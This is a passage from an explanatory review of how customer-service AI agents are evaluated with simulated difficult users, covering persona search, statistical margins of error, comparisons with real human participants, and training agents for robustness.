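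Xie and colleagues repeated the search for six other agents in telecom, programming, mathematics and delivery. Including GPT-5.4, they tested 28 combinations of agent and domain, and the score fell in all of them, by a median of 22.9 points. The smallest drop was 0.8 points, for GLM-5.2 in mathematics, and the largest was 39.5, for Qwen3.7-Plus in telecom.

Agents that do about equally well with the default user can lose very different amounts of performance with personas found by search. In telecom, Qwen3.7-Plus fell from 94.4% with the default user to 54.9% with the persona TIPER found for it, while DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 90.7% to 77.7%. But each agent was tested with a different persona, so a small drop may mean either that the agent is robust or that the search missed a more harmful persona.

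The search's results can depend heavily on which model proposes the personas. On the delivery tasks, GPT-5.4's score fell by 25.0 points when GPT-5.5 wrote the proposals and by 24.2 when DeepSeek V4 Flash did, but by only 7.5 when GLM-5.2 did. A better search might find a more harmful persona than these, so the measured drop is best treated as a rough minimum for the harm a persona can do.

Removing the validity checks made the search less effective. In telecom, GPT-5.4's drop shrank from 25.3 points to 10.5 without the integrity check and to 4.3 without the text check. This is surprising, because fewer rules should give the search more ways to make the agent fail. Xie and colleagues suggest that the checks steer the search away from tricks that work only on particular tasks. Search results can also vary by chance, so the experiment would need several searches of each kind to show whether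 the checks caused the difference.

The method is affordable for a company that already tests its agents. Model use in the 12 GPT-5.4 settings cost an estimated $1,500 to $2,500, or roughly $125 to $210 per setting.

### How large a drop stands out from noise

Results from three runs per task are quite uncertain. The telecom percentages, for example, fit 54 tasks with three valid runs each, or 162 runs with each user. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 132 runs with the default user and 91 with the searched persona.

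If all the runs were independent, the standard error of a success rate p would be

√(p(1 − p)/162).

This gives a standard error of 3.1 points for the default user and 3.9 for the searched persona. The standard error of the difference is then √(3.1² + 3.9²), or about 5 points, so the 95% margin is about 10 points either way.

That margin is too narrow because runs of the same task tend to end the same way. The published pass^k figures can be used to calculate how many tasks had each number of successes.

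| Successes in three runs | Tasks, default user | Tasks, searched persona |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38 | 19 |
| 2 | 5 | 11 |
| 1 | 8 | 12 |
| 0 | 3 | 12 |

A better calculation treats each task's average as one observation. This raises the two standard errors to 4.3 and 5.3 points, and the standard error of the difference to 6.9 points. The margin of error rises to about 13 points, which is close to half the width of the published interval of 12.3 to 38.9.

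In a test of this size, a drop of less than about 13 points could therefore be due to chance. The test has an 80% chance of detecting a persona's effect only if the true drop is at least about 19 points (2.8 standard errors). An evaluator who cares only about these 54 tasks, and not about similar ones, can ignore the variation between tasks, which reduces the 13-point margin to about 7.

Adding tasks narrows the margin of error more than adding runs. The margin would still be about 11 points with unlimited runs of the same 54 tasks, but 9 or 10 points with three runs each of 108 tasks. These figures apply if the two sets of scores are unrelated. If the same tasks are hard with both simulated users, comparing the scores task by task can narrow the margin further.

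Of the 12 intervals for GPT-5.4, those for banking, the shop and the airline extend below zero, as do eight of the 28 in the comparison across agents, so none of these drops is convincing by itself. But all 12 of GPT-5.4's scores fell, which would happen by chance only about once in 4,000 times if the personas had no effect. This is strong evidence that searched personas lower scores, though the size of the smaller drops is uncertain.

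### Fixed behaviours on the same tasks

Xie and colleagues also ran NCUser's four behaviours on the same test tasks in four domains. The table shows the percentage-point change in GPT-5.4's score for each domain. The last two columns show the average change across the four domains for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| User | Telecom | Airline | Shop | Delivery | Average, GPT-5.4 | Average, DeepSeek |
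|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatience | −6.2 | −9.0 | 0.0 | −9.2 | −6.1 | +1.1 |
| Digression | −14.2 | −2.0 | +6.2 | −5.8 | −4.0 | −1.9 |
| Incomplete messages | −5.6 | −1.3 | +4.9 | −5.8 | −2.0 | −2.1 |
| Impossible requests | +2.5 | −5.3 | +4.3 | −9.2 | −1.9 | +3.2 |
| Searched persona | −25.3 | −10.0 | −6.8 | −25.0 | −16.8 | −12.8 |

Among the fixed behaviours, only digression in telecom lowered GPT-5.4's score by more than the 13-point margin. In the shop, none of the four lowered it. The averages have a smaller margin, perhaps 7 points, but even the largest average drop for a fixed behaviour is smaller than that.

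On average, impatience harmed GPT-5.4 more than digression did. In the original NCUser experiment, digression did the most harm and impatience the least. The order was different again for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the average harm from each of the four behaviours was close to zero. So there is no good evidence for a general ranking of these behaviours for recent agents, which mostly seem to cope with them.

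TIPER's searched persona caused the largest drop in all eight combinations of agent and domain. It had an advantage because TIPER tailored it to the agent and domain, whereas NCUser's customers behave the same way towards every agent. Its lead was sometimes small. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4 lost 10.0 points with the searched persona and 9.0 with NCUser's impatient customer.

### What the searched personas do

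To find which user behaviours made GPT-5.4 fail, Xie and colleagues compared 139 pairs of runs from τ³-bench and VitaBench. In each pair, the agent had completed a task with the default user but failed the same task in a valid run with a searched persona. Two language models separately labelled the user's behaviour and the agent's mistake, and the researchers kept only the labels both models agreed on.

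In τ³-bench, the most common behaviours were giving sparse information (28.1% of the labels for the six main behaviours), adding requests one at a time (21.9%) and insisting on a single step at a time (20.8%). In VitaBench, adding requests one at a time made up 54.9% and combining several actions in one message made up 24.6%. The next table shows which mistakes occurred with which behaviours.

| What the user does | Mistakes the agent often made |
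|---|---|
| Adds requests one at a time, after the agent has started on an earlier one | Settled on an option before considering the rest, or wrongly assumed it had no tool for a step |
| Leaves out details that the agent could ask for or look up | Trusted the user's description without checking it |
| Lets the agent's wrong assumption stand | Trusted the user's description without checking it |
| Insists on single steps, refers to things vaguely or combines several actions | Various, with no typical mistake |

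A ColBench conversation shows how sparse information can harm an agent. A user with the searched persona wants a function that describes the weather from the temperature and wind speed. In a single message, the agent asks which units to use, where the cut-offs between categories lie and how long the description should be. The user replies that the units weren't specified and that he just wants a simple phrase. The agent then invents its own cut-offs, and the function fails the tests. The default user supplies the cut-offs when asked much the same thing. The task was still solvable with the searched persona, because he would have given the cut-offs if the agent had asked about them again.

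The connection is weaker in a shop conversation where the customer wants a laptop order sent to another address, a different laptop in that order and a different watch in a second order. With the default user, GPT-5.4 makes all three changes. The searched persona deals with one item at a time and mentions the address late, but before GPT-5.4 has changed anything. After he approves a summary of all three changes, GPT-5.4 wrongly claims that the policy allows only one change to the laptop order. He chooses the address change, so the laptop stays the same and the run fails.

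In both shop conversations, the agent had all the facts before it acted, so the late request may not have caused the mistake. GPT-5.4 fails about a fifth of its shop runs even with the default user, so choosing pairs in which the default run succeeded and the other failed will include some of these ordinary failures. Xie and colleagues therefore describe the links between behaviours and mistakes as associations, not causes.

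The labels also can't show whether anger or digression matters, because the judges' list of ten behaviours has no category for either and the researchers discarded labels outside the list. In the programming search, the researchers told GPT-5.5 in its instructions that emotional volatility alone doesn't work. The runs with NCUser's impatient and digressing customers are better evidence on this point.

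### When another model plays the user

The main weakness of TIPER's results is that they depend on which model plays the user. The drop of 25.3 points in telecom shrank to less than 5 when DeepSeek V4 Flash or Claude Sonnet 5 played the user. A drop that small is well within the noise, so the persona may have had no effect with these models. The large and small drops differ by about 20 points, which is only just more than the margin of error of about 19, so the difference is probably real.

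The effect also shrank on the delivery tasks, from 25.0 points to 12.5 with DeepSeek V4 Flash simulating the user and 5.8 with Claude Sonnet 5. However, GPT-5.4 still became much less consistent. The share of tasks it completed in all three runs fell by 20.0 points with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 17.5 with Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 22.5 in the original test.

A persona found by search therefore shows how an agent copes with a written description as acted by one model. The weaknesses to fix first are those that appear with several different models playing the user. Using several models during the search would be more expensive, but it would favour personas whose effect doesn't depend on one model playing them.

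### Searching for messages, realistic users or new turns

Other researchers have automated the search in different ways. Instead of a lasting persona, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, look for harmful changes to individual messages. A language model rewrites what the user says to make it ambiguous, contradictory, full of irrelevant details, off topic or a test of the limits of the agent's knowledge. The search adjusts this model's instructions θ to solve

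θ* = argmax L(A_ref, G(x; θ)), with the task still solvable.

Here x is the original message, G(x; θ) is the rewritten message, A_ref is a strong reference agent such as o3, and L is the loss in A_ref's performance. Wang and colleagues then freeze the instructions and use them to test 24 models. All the agents face the same kind of noise, so the comparison is fairer than it would be if personas were tailored to each agent. But the method can miss weaknesses that the reference agent doesn't have.

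The most harmful type of message varied with the domain. On the shop tasks, ambiguous messages lowered scores most for all 17 models with detailed results. On the in-store tasks, contradictory messages lowered scores most for 16 of the 17. GPT-5.2's score, for example, fell from 73.2% to 55.2% with ambiguous messages in the shop tasks, and from 65.0% to 45.0% with contradictory ones in the in-store tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that contradiction does the most harm overall. Their shop results conflict with their other conclusion, that ambiguity has only a limited effect.

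Some of the other results look unreliable. On the delivery tasks, o3's score rose from 39% to 56% when users added irrelevant details, although these are supposed to make the tasks harder. The airline percentages appear to come from only 12 tasks, each run four times, which is too few to rank five types of message with any confidence.

A second approach looks for lifelike users instead of harmful ones. Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, describe PPol, which evolves a program that writes ten personas for each task. The search rates each version of the program by a weighted sum:

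M = λ_h × H + λ_b × C, where λ_h + λ_b = 1.

H is human-likeness, a classifier's estimate of the probability that the user is a real person. The classifier uses 19 features of the messages, such as length, politeness and how often the user objects. C is coverage, which is high when every real user in the reference data has a similar persona and every persona has a similar real user. Ten versions of the same angry customer would get a poor coverage score, even if each one was convincing.

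On the shop tasks, with Qwen3-Next simulating the user, the search raised human-likeness from 0.11 to 0.78 and coverage from 0.05 to 0.60. Real users scored 0.95 and 0.61. The search optimises these measures, so high scores are expected. Chopra and colleagues therefore also asked 16 people to judge conversations without knowing which users were real. They judged PPol's users to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real users and 46.5% for the default simulator.

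The researchers first started the search with four traits: terseness, scepticism, frustration and ambiguity. Starting with polite, patient and forthcoming users instead led to about the same final scores, so the difficult behaviour seems to come largely from the data on real users rather than the starting list.

Xie and colleagues included PPol in their comparison but changed its goal to lowering the agent's score. GPT-5.4 then lost 1.9 points on telecom tasks, 1.0 on airline tasks and 10.0 on delivery tasks. These losses are much smaller than those with TIPER, but they don't show how the agent would do with the lifelike users PPol was meant to produce.

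A third approach reuses conversations the evaluator has already run. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) describes DIVERT, a program that saves the state of the conversation and the tools before each user message. A language model picks the message where a different reply would most change what the agent does next. DIVERT then writes three alternatives, chooses the one least similar to the original and continues from the saved state without rerunning the earlier turns.

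Nakash and colleagues compared running 12 full conversations per task with running eight full conversations and four such branches. With GPT-OSS-120B as the agent, branching raised the number of failures found per 100,000 agent tokens from 13.6 to 16.2. The average number of tasks per domain with at least one failure rose only from 78 to 81, so the main benefit of branching was that it used fewer agent tokens per failure found.

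Some of the failures DIVERT finds may be caused by the simulated user rather than the agent. In a check on the airline tasks, a language model judged that about 25% of the new messages failed to match the user's intent, compared with 28% of the default simulator's, and DIVERT doesn't filter these messages out. Because DIVERT deliberately chooses unusual replies, the share of its conversations that fail is also not an estimate of the agent's ordinary failure rate.

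The methods therefore suit different purposes.

| Method | What varies | What the search looks for | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCUser | Four chosen behaviours | No search | Measuring the effect of a known behaviour |
| TIPER | A lasting persona | The largest drop for one agent in valid runs | Finding one agent's weaknesses |
| AgentNoiseBench | Individual messages | The largest drop for a reference agent | Comparing many agents under the same noise |
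| PPol | Ten personas per task | Similarity to real users and variety | Testing with a range of lifelike users |
| DIVERT | One message in a saved conversation | Replies unlike the original | Finding more failures for the same cost |

### Why the worst persona gives no average

A company may want to know how often its agent will succeed with all its customers. That average is

S = Σ w_k × s_k,

where s_k is the success rate with customers of type k and w_k is the share of customers who belong to that type. A search for the worst persona estimates the lowest s_k it can find, but provides no information about w_k.

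TIPER's result for GPT-5.4 doesn't depend on how many telecom customers behave like the persona it found, but the agent's average success rate does. If 2% of customers behaved like that persona and the rest like the default user, the average would be 81.5% − 0.02 × 25.3 percentage points, or about 81.0%. If 40% did, it would be 71.4%.

The persona may not correspond to any real group of customers. TIPER selects the combination of habits that makes the agent fail, and the simulated user keeps those habits in every message and every task. A real customer may leave out details in one message and give a full account in the next. Other customers may also be easier or harder for the agent than the default user, which would change its average performance even if nobody behaved like the worst persona.

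A rare persona can still expose a fault worth fixing, especially if the fault leads to expensive mistakes. But to estimate the average, the company needs data on how its real customers behave and how well the agent serves them.

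## Whether simulated difficult users resemble real people

An agent may have different success rates with simulated users and real customers even when both behave alike, writing equally short messages and showing the same reluctance to give details. Researchers therefore measure similarity in behaviour separately from outcome calibration, which is how closely the agent's successes and failures with simulated users match those with people. Both measurements require people to do the same tasks as the simulated users.

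### People in place of the simulator

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, researchers recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a platform for paid study participants. Each person read a customer's instructions and played that customer in a chat with a GPT-5.2 agent. Three separate groups each covered all 165 τ-bench tasks, producing 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

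The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, up to 77.8% of the time. It succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users than it did with people, but the researchers think this was because those models struggled to follow complicated instructions.

GPT-4o's behaviour as a customer differed from people's in several ways.

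| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite word such as "please" or "sorry" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach, for example with "instead" | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and zip code, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". When it asked which order he meant, he wrote, "I am not sure." GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the same facts in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number before being asked, and thanked the agent at the end. The person needed eight turns, while GPT-4o needed three.

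People and simulators also reacted differently when an agent brought up the wrong flight booking. The person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, playing the user, apologised and then told the agent to add three bags to a booking the agent had just said was for a different trip.

These examples show how people and simulators can react differently to mistakes, but not how often they do. The researchers counted certain words in all of the customer's messages, not just those after an agent's error, so the counts don't measure this either. In a subset of 50 tasks, only 1.3% of people's messages contained words of emotion or frustration. At least among these participants, the usual difficulty was that they wrote tersely rather than angrily.

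### The User-Sim Index

The researchers combine six measures into a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + (1 − ECE) × 100 + Eval) / 6.

D1 to D4 cover communication style, the way the user gives information, clarification and reactions to errors. Each is the average of several comparisons such as the ones in the table above. If a behaviour's rate is M for the simulator and H for people, the comparison scores

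2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100.

Equal rates give a score of 100. GPT-4o scores about 7 for short messages (2 × 1.0 / (1.0 + 29.0) × 100) and about 48 for politeness.

ECE, the expected calibration error, measures the gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, find the gap at each level, and average the gaps, giving more weight to levels with more tasks. Eval measures how closely the simulator's survey ratings of the agent match people's ratings.

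The next table shows four results, with calibration error converted to points out of 100. The first row compares one group of people with the other groups, so it shows roughly the best score a simulator could achieve.

| User | Style | Information | Clarification | Reactions | Ratings | Outcomes | USI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 91.9 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 88.1 | 76.0 |
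| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 90.4 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 91.9 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of the lowest, but its outcomes matched people's as closely as another group of people's did. It would have predicted this agent's success rate better than DeepSeek V3.1, even though it behaved less like a person.

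The researchers also tried to make GPT-5-mini more realistic. In a persona prompt based on their findings, they instructed it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and emotional wording became rarer instead of more common. The calibration error grew from 0.18 to 0.29, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

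Most of that fall comes from the score for reactions, which dropped from 73.6 to 50.1 and depends partly on very rare words. When a simulator's share of emotional messages falls from 1.3% to 0.7%, the score comparing it with people drops from 100 to about 70, although the difference is probably only a few messages in 50 conversations. The larger calibration error is a better reason for caution. The result comes from one prompt for one model, and a better prompt might work, but an evaluator can't assume that a more difficult persona is more realistic.

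### Who causes the failures

A lower success rate with people doesn't necessarily mean the agent handles them badly. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) read 45 failed shop conversations that a GPT-4o agent had with simulated users and 45 that it had with people, matched for difficulty.

| Who caused the failure | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
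| User | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Something else | 8.9% | 2.2% |

Participants caused most of their own failures, for example by misunderstanding something or doing only part of what the agent asked. Real customers make mistakes too, but they don't have to learn what they want from a paragraph of instructions. A participant who overlooks the second item in that paragraph lowers the agent's score, but a customer who owns both items might not make that mistake.

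Other features of these studies could make participants easier than real customers. They are paid to finish the task, so they have less reason to leave, and the agent's mistakes don't affect them. In the Sim2Real study, the researchers also dropped conversations in which GPT-5 judged the participant's acting or survey answers too poor. One researcher checked 51 conversations by hand and accepted 40, six of which GPT-5 had rejected. This filter may remove careless participants, but some real customers are careless too. Paid role-players are therefore an imperfect standard, and the bias could go in either direction.

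Participants judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic database check. Some may have missed a mistake, and the check may sometimes have been too strict. The 63.6% figure is the share of conversations that passed this check, so it doesn't measure how many customers were satisfied.

### Errors that an average hides

Seshadri and colleagues first ran all 115 shop tasks with each of four models simulating the user. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 75.9% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. UserProxyBench found a larger range with a newer agent, so a result from one simulator is weak evidence about real people.

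The human study used 18 of these tasks. GPT-4o had played the user five times on each task, and the study included three tasks at each possible success rate (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%). Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each did four tasks.

With American participants, the agent's average success rate was 45.2%, 4.8 points below its 50% with the simulator. But when tasks were grouped by difficulty, the gap averaged 15.1 points, weighted by the number of conversations. On tasks where the agent always failed with the simulator, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time. The overall gap was smaller because the simulator understated the agent's success on the first group and overstated it on the second, and these errors largely cancelled out.

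Part of the error on the hardest tasks may come from how the researchers sorted them, because they used the same five runs to choose the tasks and to score the simulator. An agent that really succeeds at a task 30.8% of the time would still fail all five runs about 16% of the time, and the researchers had 115 tasks to choose from. New simulated runs would therefore probably have scored above 0% on some of the hardest tasks. Chance failures of this kind can't explain the 21-point error at the 60% level, but that result comes from only three tasks.

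The simulator also matched some groups of people better than others.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference between the two American groups remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty (p < 0.001). It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. Success did not differ between countries by a statistically significant amount.

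The study shows that the agent served one American group worse, but it does not show that dialect was the reason. All participants in the first group were white and all in the second were Black, and the groups may have differed in other ways that affect how people use a chatbot. An agent that performs well on average in simulation can still fail many more of one group's requests, and the default simulator does not reveal this.

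Changing the simulator's prompt reduced the calibration error for some groups and increased it for others. Telling GPT-4o to use polite words sparingly reduced the error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but increased it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator an Indian name and home city reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, while giving it a Kenyan name and Nairobi as its home city increased the error for Kenyan participants by 8.6. These shifts are uncertain because the researchers sorted the 18 tasks into new difficulty levels after each change, again based on five runs per task.

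### When a lifelike user gives the wrong score

In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) tested whether personas that make a simulator more lifelike also make the agent's results more accurate. They took 483 human conversations from the Sim2Real study, in which the agent succeeded 61% of the time, and replayed the tasks with different simulators.

A method called CUE learns from differences between real people's messages and those that language models write in the same situation. It compresses how a person behaves in a conversation into a list of numbers, then turns those numbers into written instructions for any model that plays the user. It can also generate new lists to simulate users who don't copy any particular person.

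The table compares CUE with PPol (which evolves lifelike personas), RealUserSim's real-user profiles, and no persona. A lower detection score means that a language model judge was less able to tell the simulated users from people. The outcome gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people.

| Persona method | GPT-5.4 mini, detection score | GPT-5.4 mini, outcome gap | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, detection score | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, outcome gap |
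|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 9 | 0.38 | 21 |
| PPol | 0.09 | 22 | 0.17 | 34 |
| RealUserSim | 0.24 | 11 | 0.32 | 32 |
| CUE | 0.18 | 9 | 0.14 | 12 |

With GPT-5.4 mini as the user, PPol was the hardest to tell from a person but had the largest outcome gap. The simulator with no persona was the easiest to recognise, yet its gap was as small as CUE's. CUE did much better than the alternatives with Gemini, but with Llama 3.1 8B it was 35 points off, compared with 21 for the simulator with no persona.

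A likely reason is that personas make simulators commit more errors of their own. With Gemini, the share of failures caused by the user differed from the share with human users by 67 percentage points for PPol and 62 for RealUserSim, but by only 6 for CUE and 12 for no persona. A model prompted to sound curt may lose track of what it has to ask for.

Predicting the result of a particular conversation was harder. For each human conversation, CUE extracted the person's behaviour and replayed the task. Kantharuban and Mueller then measured how well the two results matched using macro-F1, which gives successes and failures equal weight. CUE scored between 0.46 and 0.62, depending on the model, and simulators without a persona scored between 0.50 and 0.56. Random guesses with the correct overall success rate would score about 0.50. The simulators are therefore little help in predicting which individual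 conversations fail, though the results of two people doing the same task might not match very well either.

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* tested the measures themselves by damaging a simulator in ten ways. One damaged version approved broken work, for example, and another favoured a particular agent. The simulated users worked with an agent to build things such as web apps and documents. Three existing sets of measures each gave a lower score to only five or six of the ten damaged simulators. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index was also only slightly better than chance at separating groups of normal simulated users from groups who approved broken work, scoring 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

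The researchers propose new measures of whether the simulator ranks agents as real users do, whether simulated users as a group behave like people, and whether each simulated user keeps to the goal, requirements and manner of the person it represents. Each of the ten faults showed up on at least one of these measures, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if the same researchers had not chosen the faults.

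One of the faults, making users stop too early, also exposed a weakness in their new measures. Their normal simulator sent more messages per conversation than real users did, so cutting its conversations short brought them closer to the real length and made the group look more human. When the researchers compared six simulators on 351 real sessions, none was best at all three things. The one that ranked agents most accurately was not the one that behaved most like people.

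### Behaviours that simulators miss or invent

To estimate how common a behaviour is among users, researchers need many conversations that people started for their own reasons. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) used 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat. A language model extracted each user's goal, and 24 simulators pursued the same goals with a new assistant. Another model described how each user, real or simulated, behaved, including how they made requests, responded and gave background. The researchers grouped similar descriptions into 500 types of behaviour and compared how often each type occurred among real and simulated users.

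Their main measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½ (P + Q).

P and Q are the shares of real and simulated conversations that belong to each type, and KL is a standard measure of how far one set of shares is from another. The divergence is 0 when each type has the same share in both. Between two sets of real users, it was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. For the closest simulators, it was 0.246 for coding (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 0.411 for writing (UserLM-8b, which was trained on WildChat). Part of the gap may exist because the simulated users talked to a different assistant than the real users did.

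In coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro was fairly good at imitating users who reject a proposal or ask for an alternative. It rarely imitated the terse, businesslike users who just give orders, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that real users seldom express.

Combining simulators with different habits helped a little. When Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each played some of the users, the divergence for coding fell from 0.246 to 0.226. Combining similar simulators didn't help, and many were similar, especially those using models from the same family. An agent's success with three simulators is therefore weaker evidence than success in three independent tests, because all three simulators may leave out the same kinds of user.

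Liang Chen studied real customers with their own money at stake. According to *When AI plays the customer*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, Chen analysed 2,790 sales conversations between an AI agent and people using a matchmaking service in China, 793 of which led to a payment. Simulators received the same conversation histories and wrote the customer's next reply. Chen distinguishes communicative fidelity (sounding like a customer) from decision fidelity (deciding like one).

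The simulators behaved much like the customers who eventually paid, but were much further off for the roughly 72% who didn't. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of cases, compared with 13.5% for simulated ones. Simulated non-buyers also deliberated more, for example by asking about the price (40.1% versus 21.9%). Telling the simulators they could disengage made them more resistant, even when they were playing customers who went on to buy.

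Simulated customers who keep replying when real ones would stop are a more serious problem for an agent test than overly polite ones. An agent that keeps pressing a reluctant customer may look good if the simulated customer responds with another question instead of going silent. Chen's comparison covers only the next reply, so it doesn't show how much the success rate over whole conversations would change.

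### Weighting results by how often a behaviour occurs

A simulated user can be a useful stress test even if its behaviour isn't typical. But to estimate how often the agent will succeed after launch, the evaluator has to weight each result by how common that behaviour is among real customers.

Suppose a company tests two agents with four kinds of simulated customer and runs 1,000 conversations with each kind. It labels a random sample of its real conversations to find out how common each kind of customer is. All the figures are invented.

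| Customer | Share of the test | Share of real conversations | Agent A succeeds | Agent B succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and cooperative | 25% | 70% | 85% | 76% |
| Terse, answers only when asked | 25% | 20% | 70% | 75% |
| Changes the goal | 25% | 6% | 60% | 75% |
| Gives up early | 25% | 4% | 40% | 60% |
| **Average, weighted by share of the test** | | | **63.8%** | **71.5%** |
| **Average, weighted by real share** | | | **78.7%** | **75.1%** |

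Agent B wins the stress test by almost 8 points, but agent A would serve more of this company's customers. For agent A the second average is

0.70 × 85 + 0.20 × 70 + 0.06 × 60 + 0.04 × 40 = 78.7.

The 3.6-point difference between the agents is larger than the margin of error, which is about 2.6 points if all runs are independent.

The weights correct for how common each kind of customer is, but not for simulated customers who are easier or harder than real ones of the same kind. To correct for this, the company can have people do a sample of the same tasks and add the difference:

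S = Σ w_k × (s_k + d_k).

Here w_k and s_k are the real shares and simulated success rates from the table, and d_k is the success rate with people minus the rate with the simulator on the same tasks. Suppose agent A does 5 points worse with cooperative people than with their simulated counterparts, and 12 points worse with terse people. Its estimated success rate falls by 0.70 × 5 + 0.20 × 12 = 5.9 points, to 72.8%. The two rarer kinds of user make up only 10% of conversations, so a 30-point error for both would change the result by 3 points. The company should therefore do most of its human testing with the common kinds. It also has to test agent B with people, because the simulator may overestimate one agent's success rate more than the other's.

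Estimating the shares accurately can be harder than calculating the weighted average. As Hindustan Times points out, a company's records have to include unanswered messages, dropped calls and chats that customers abandoned after one turn, or the people who give up will be missing from the data. The shares also depend partly on the agent. If agent B asks more questions than the company's current one, some cooperative customers may lose patience with it. If the share who give up rose from 4% to 14% and the cooperative share fell by the same amount, agent B's weighted average would fall from 75.1% to 73.5%. The company could find out whether this happens only by trying agent B with a small number of real customers.

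## Making agents more robust to difficult users

Researchers usually try to make agents cope better with difficult users by training them on conversations with such users. If an agent's score then rises, it may have become more robust, or it may only have learned the habits of one simulator. An agent that has learned to deal with missing information may also start asking customers for things it doesn't need. To check for both problems, researchers have to test the agent with users it didn't meet in training and count its unnecessary questions.

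### Imitating successful conversations

Small models are cheap to run, so companies often train one to imitate a larger model's work on their own tasks. Shim and colleagues did this with MultiWOZ bookings. They collected 1,308 conversations in which GPT-4.1-mini had successfully served a cooperative NCUser customer, and split them into 25,511 examples, one for each step the agent took. They then trained three small models to reproduce each step from the conversation up to that point. Training raised the models' success rate with cooperative customers from below 4% in most cases to over 90%, but they did less well with difficult customers.

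The researchers then trained one of the three models, Qwen2.5-3B, on two mixtures of the same size, each with 40% cooperative conversations. The even mixture also had 15% of each difficult behaviour. The weighted mixture had 30% incomplete messages and 10% of each other difficult behaviour. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Training conversations | Cooperative | Impossible requests | Digression | Impatience | Incomplete messages | Average |
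|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative only | 91.6 | 61.2 | 83.1 | 85.1 | 73.0 | 78.8 |
| Even mixture | 93.5 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 89.6 | 78.4 | 86.9 |
| More incomplete messages | 91.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 87.6 | 82.3 | 86.6 |

The even mixture helped with every kind of customer, but about 60% of the rise in the average came from impossible requests. The agent trained only on cooperative customers had no training examples of turning down such a request. When customers made impossible requests, it repeated a documentation lookup 1.86 times per conversation, compared with 0.07 times with cooperative customers.

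Giving incomplete messages more weight raised the score for that behaviour by 3.9 points and lowered three of the others by about 2 points each. If each score comes from 356 runs, as in the main NCUser experiment, differences of up to 5 or 6 points may be due to chance, so these changes may not reflect a real trade-off. Shim and colleagues suggest weighting the behaviours equally by default, with more weight for any type of customer a company particularly needs to serve well.

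The test customers came from the same simulator as the training customers and showed the same four behaviours, so the gains may not carry over to other users. Training on three behaviours and testing on the fourth would be a simple first check. The success rates also don't show whether the agent now asks more questions than it needs to.

### Reinforcement learning with incomplete replies

An agent that learns by imitation can only copy solutions that another model has already found. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries the task itself and receives a reward when it succeeds. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to test whether practice with users who volunteer less information makes an agent better at serving them.

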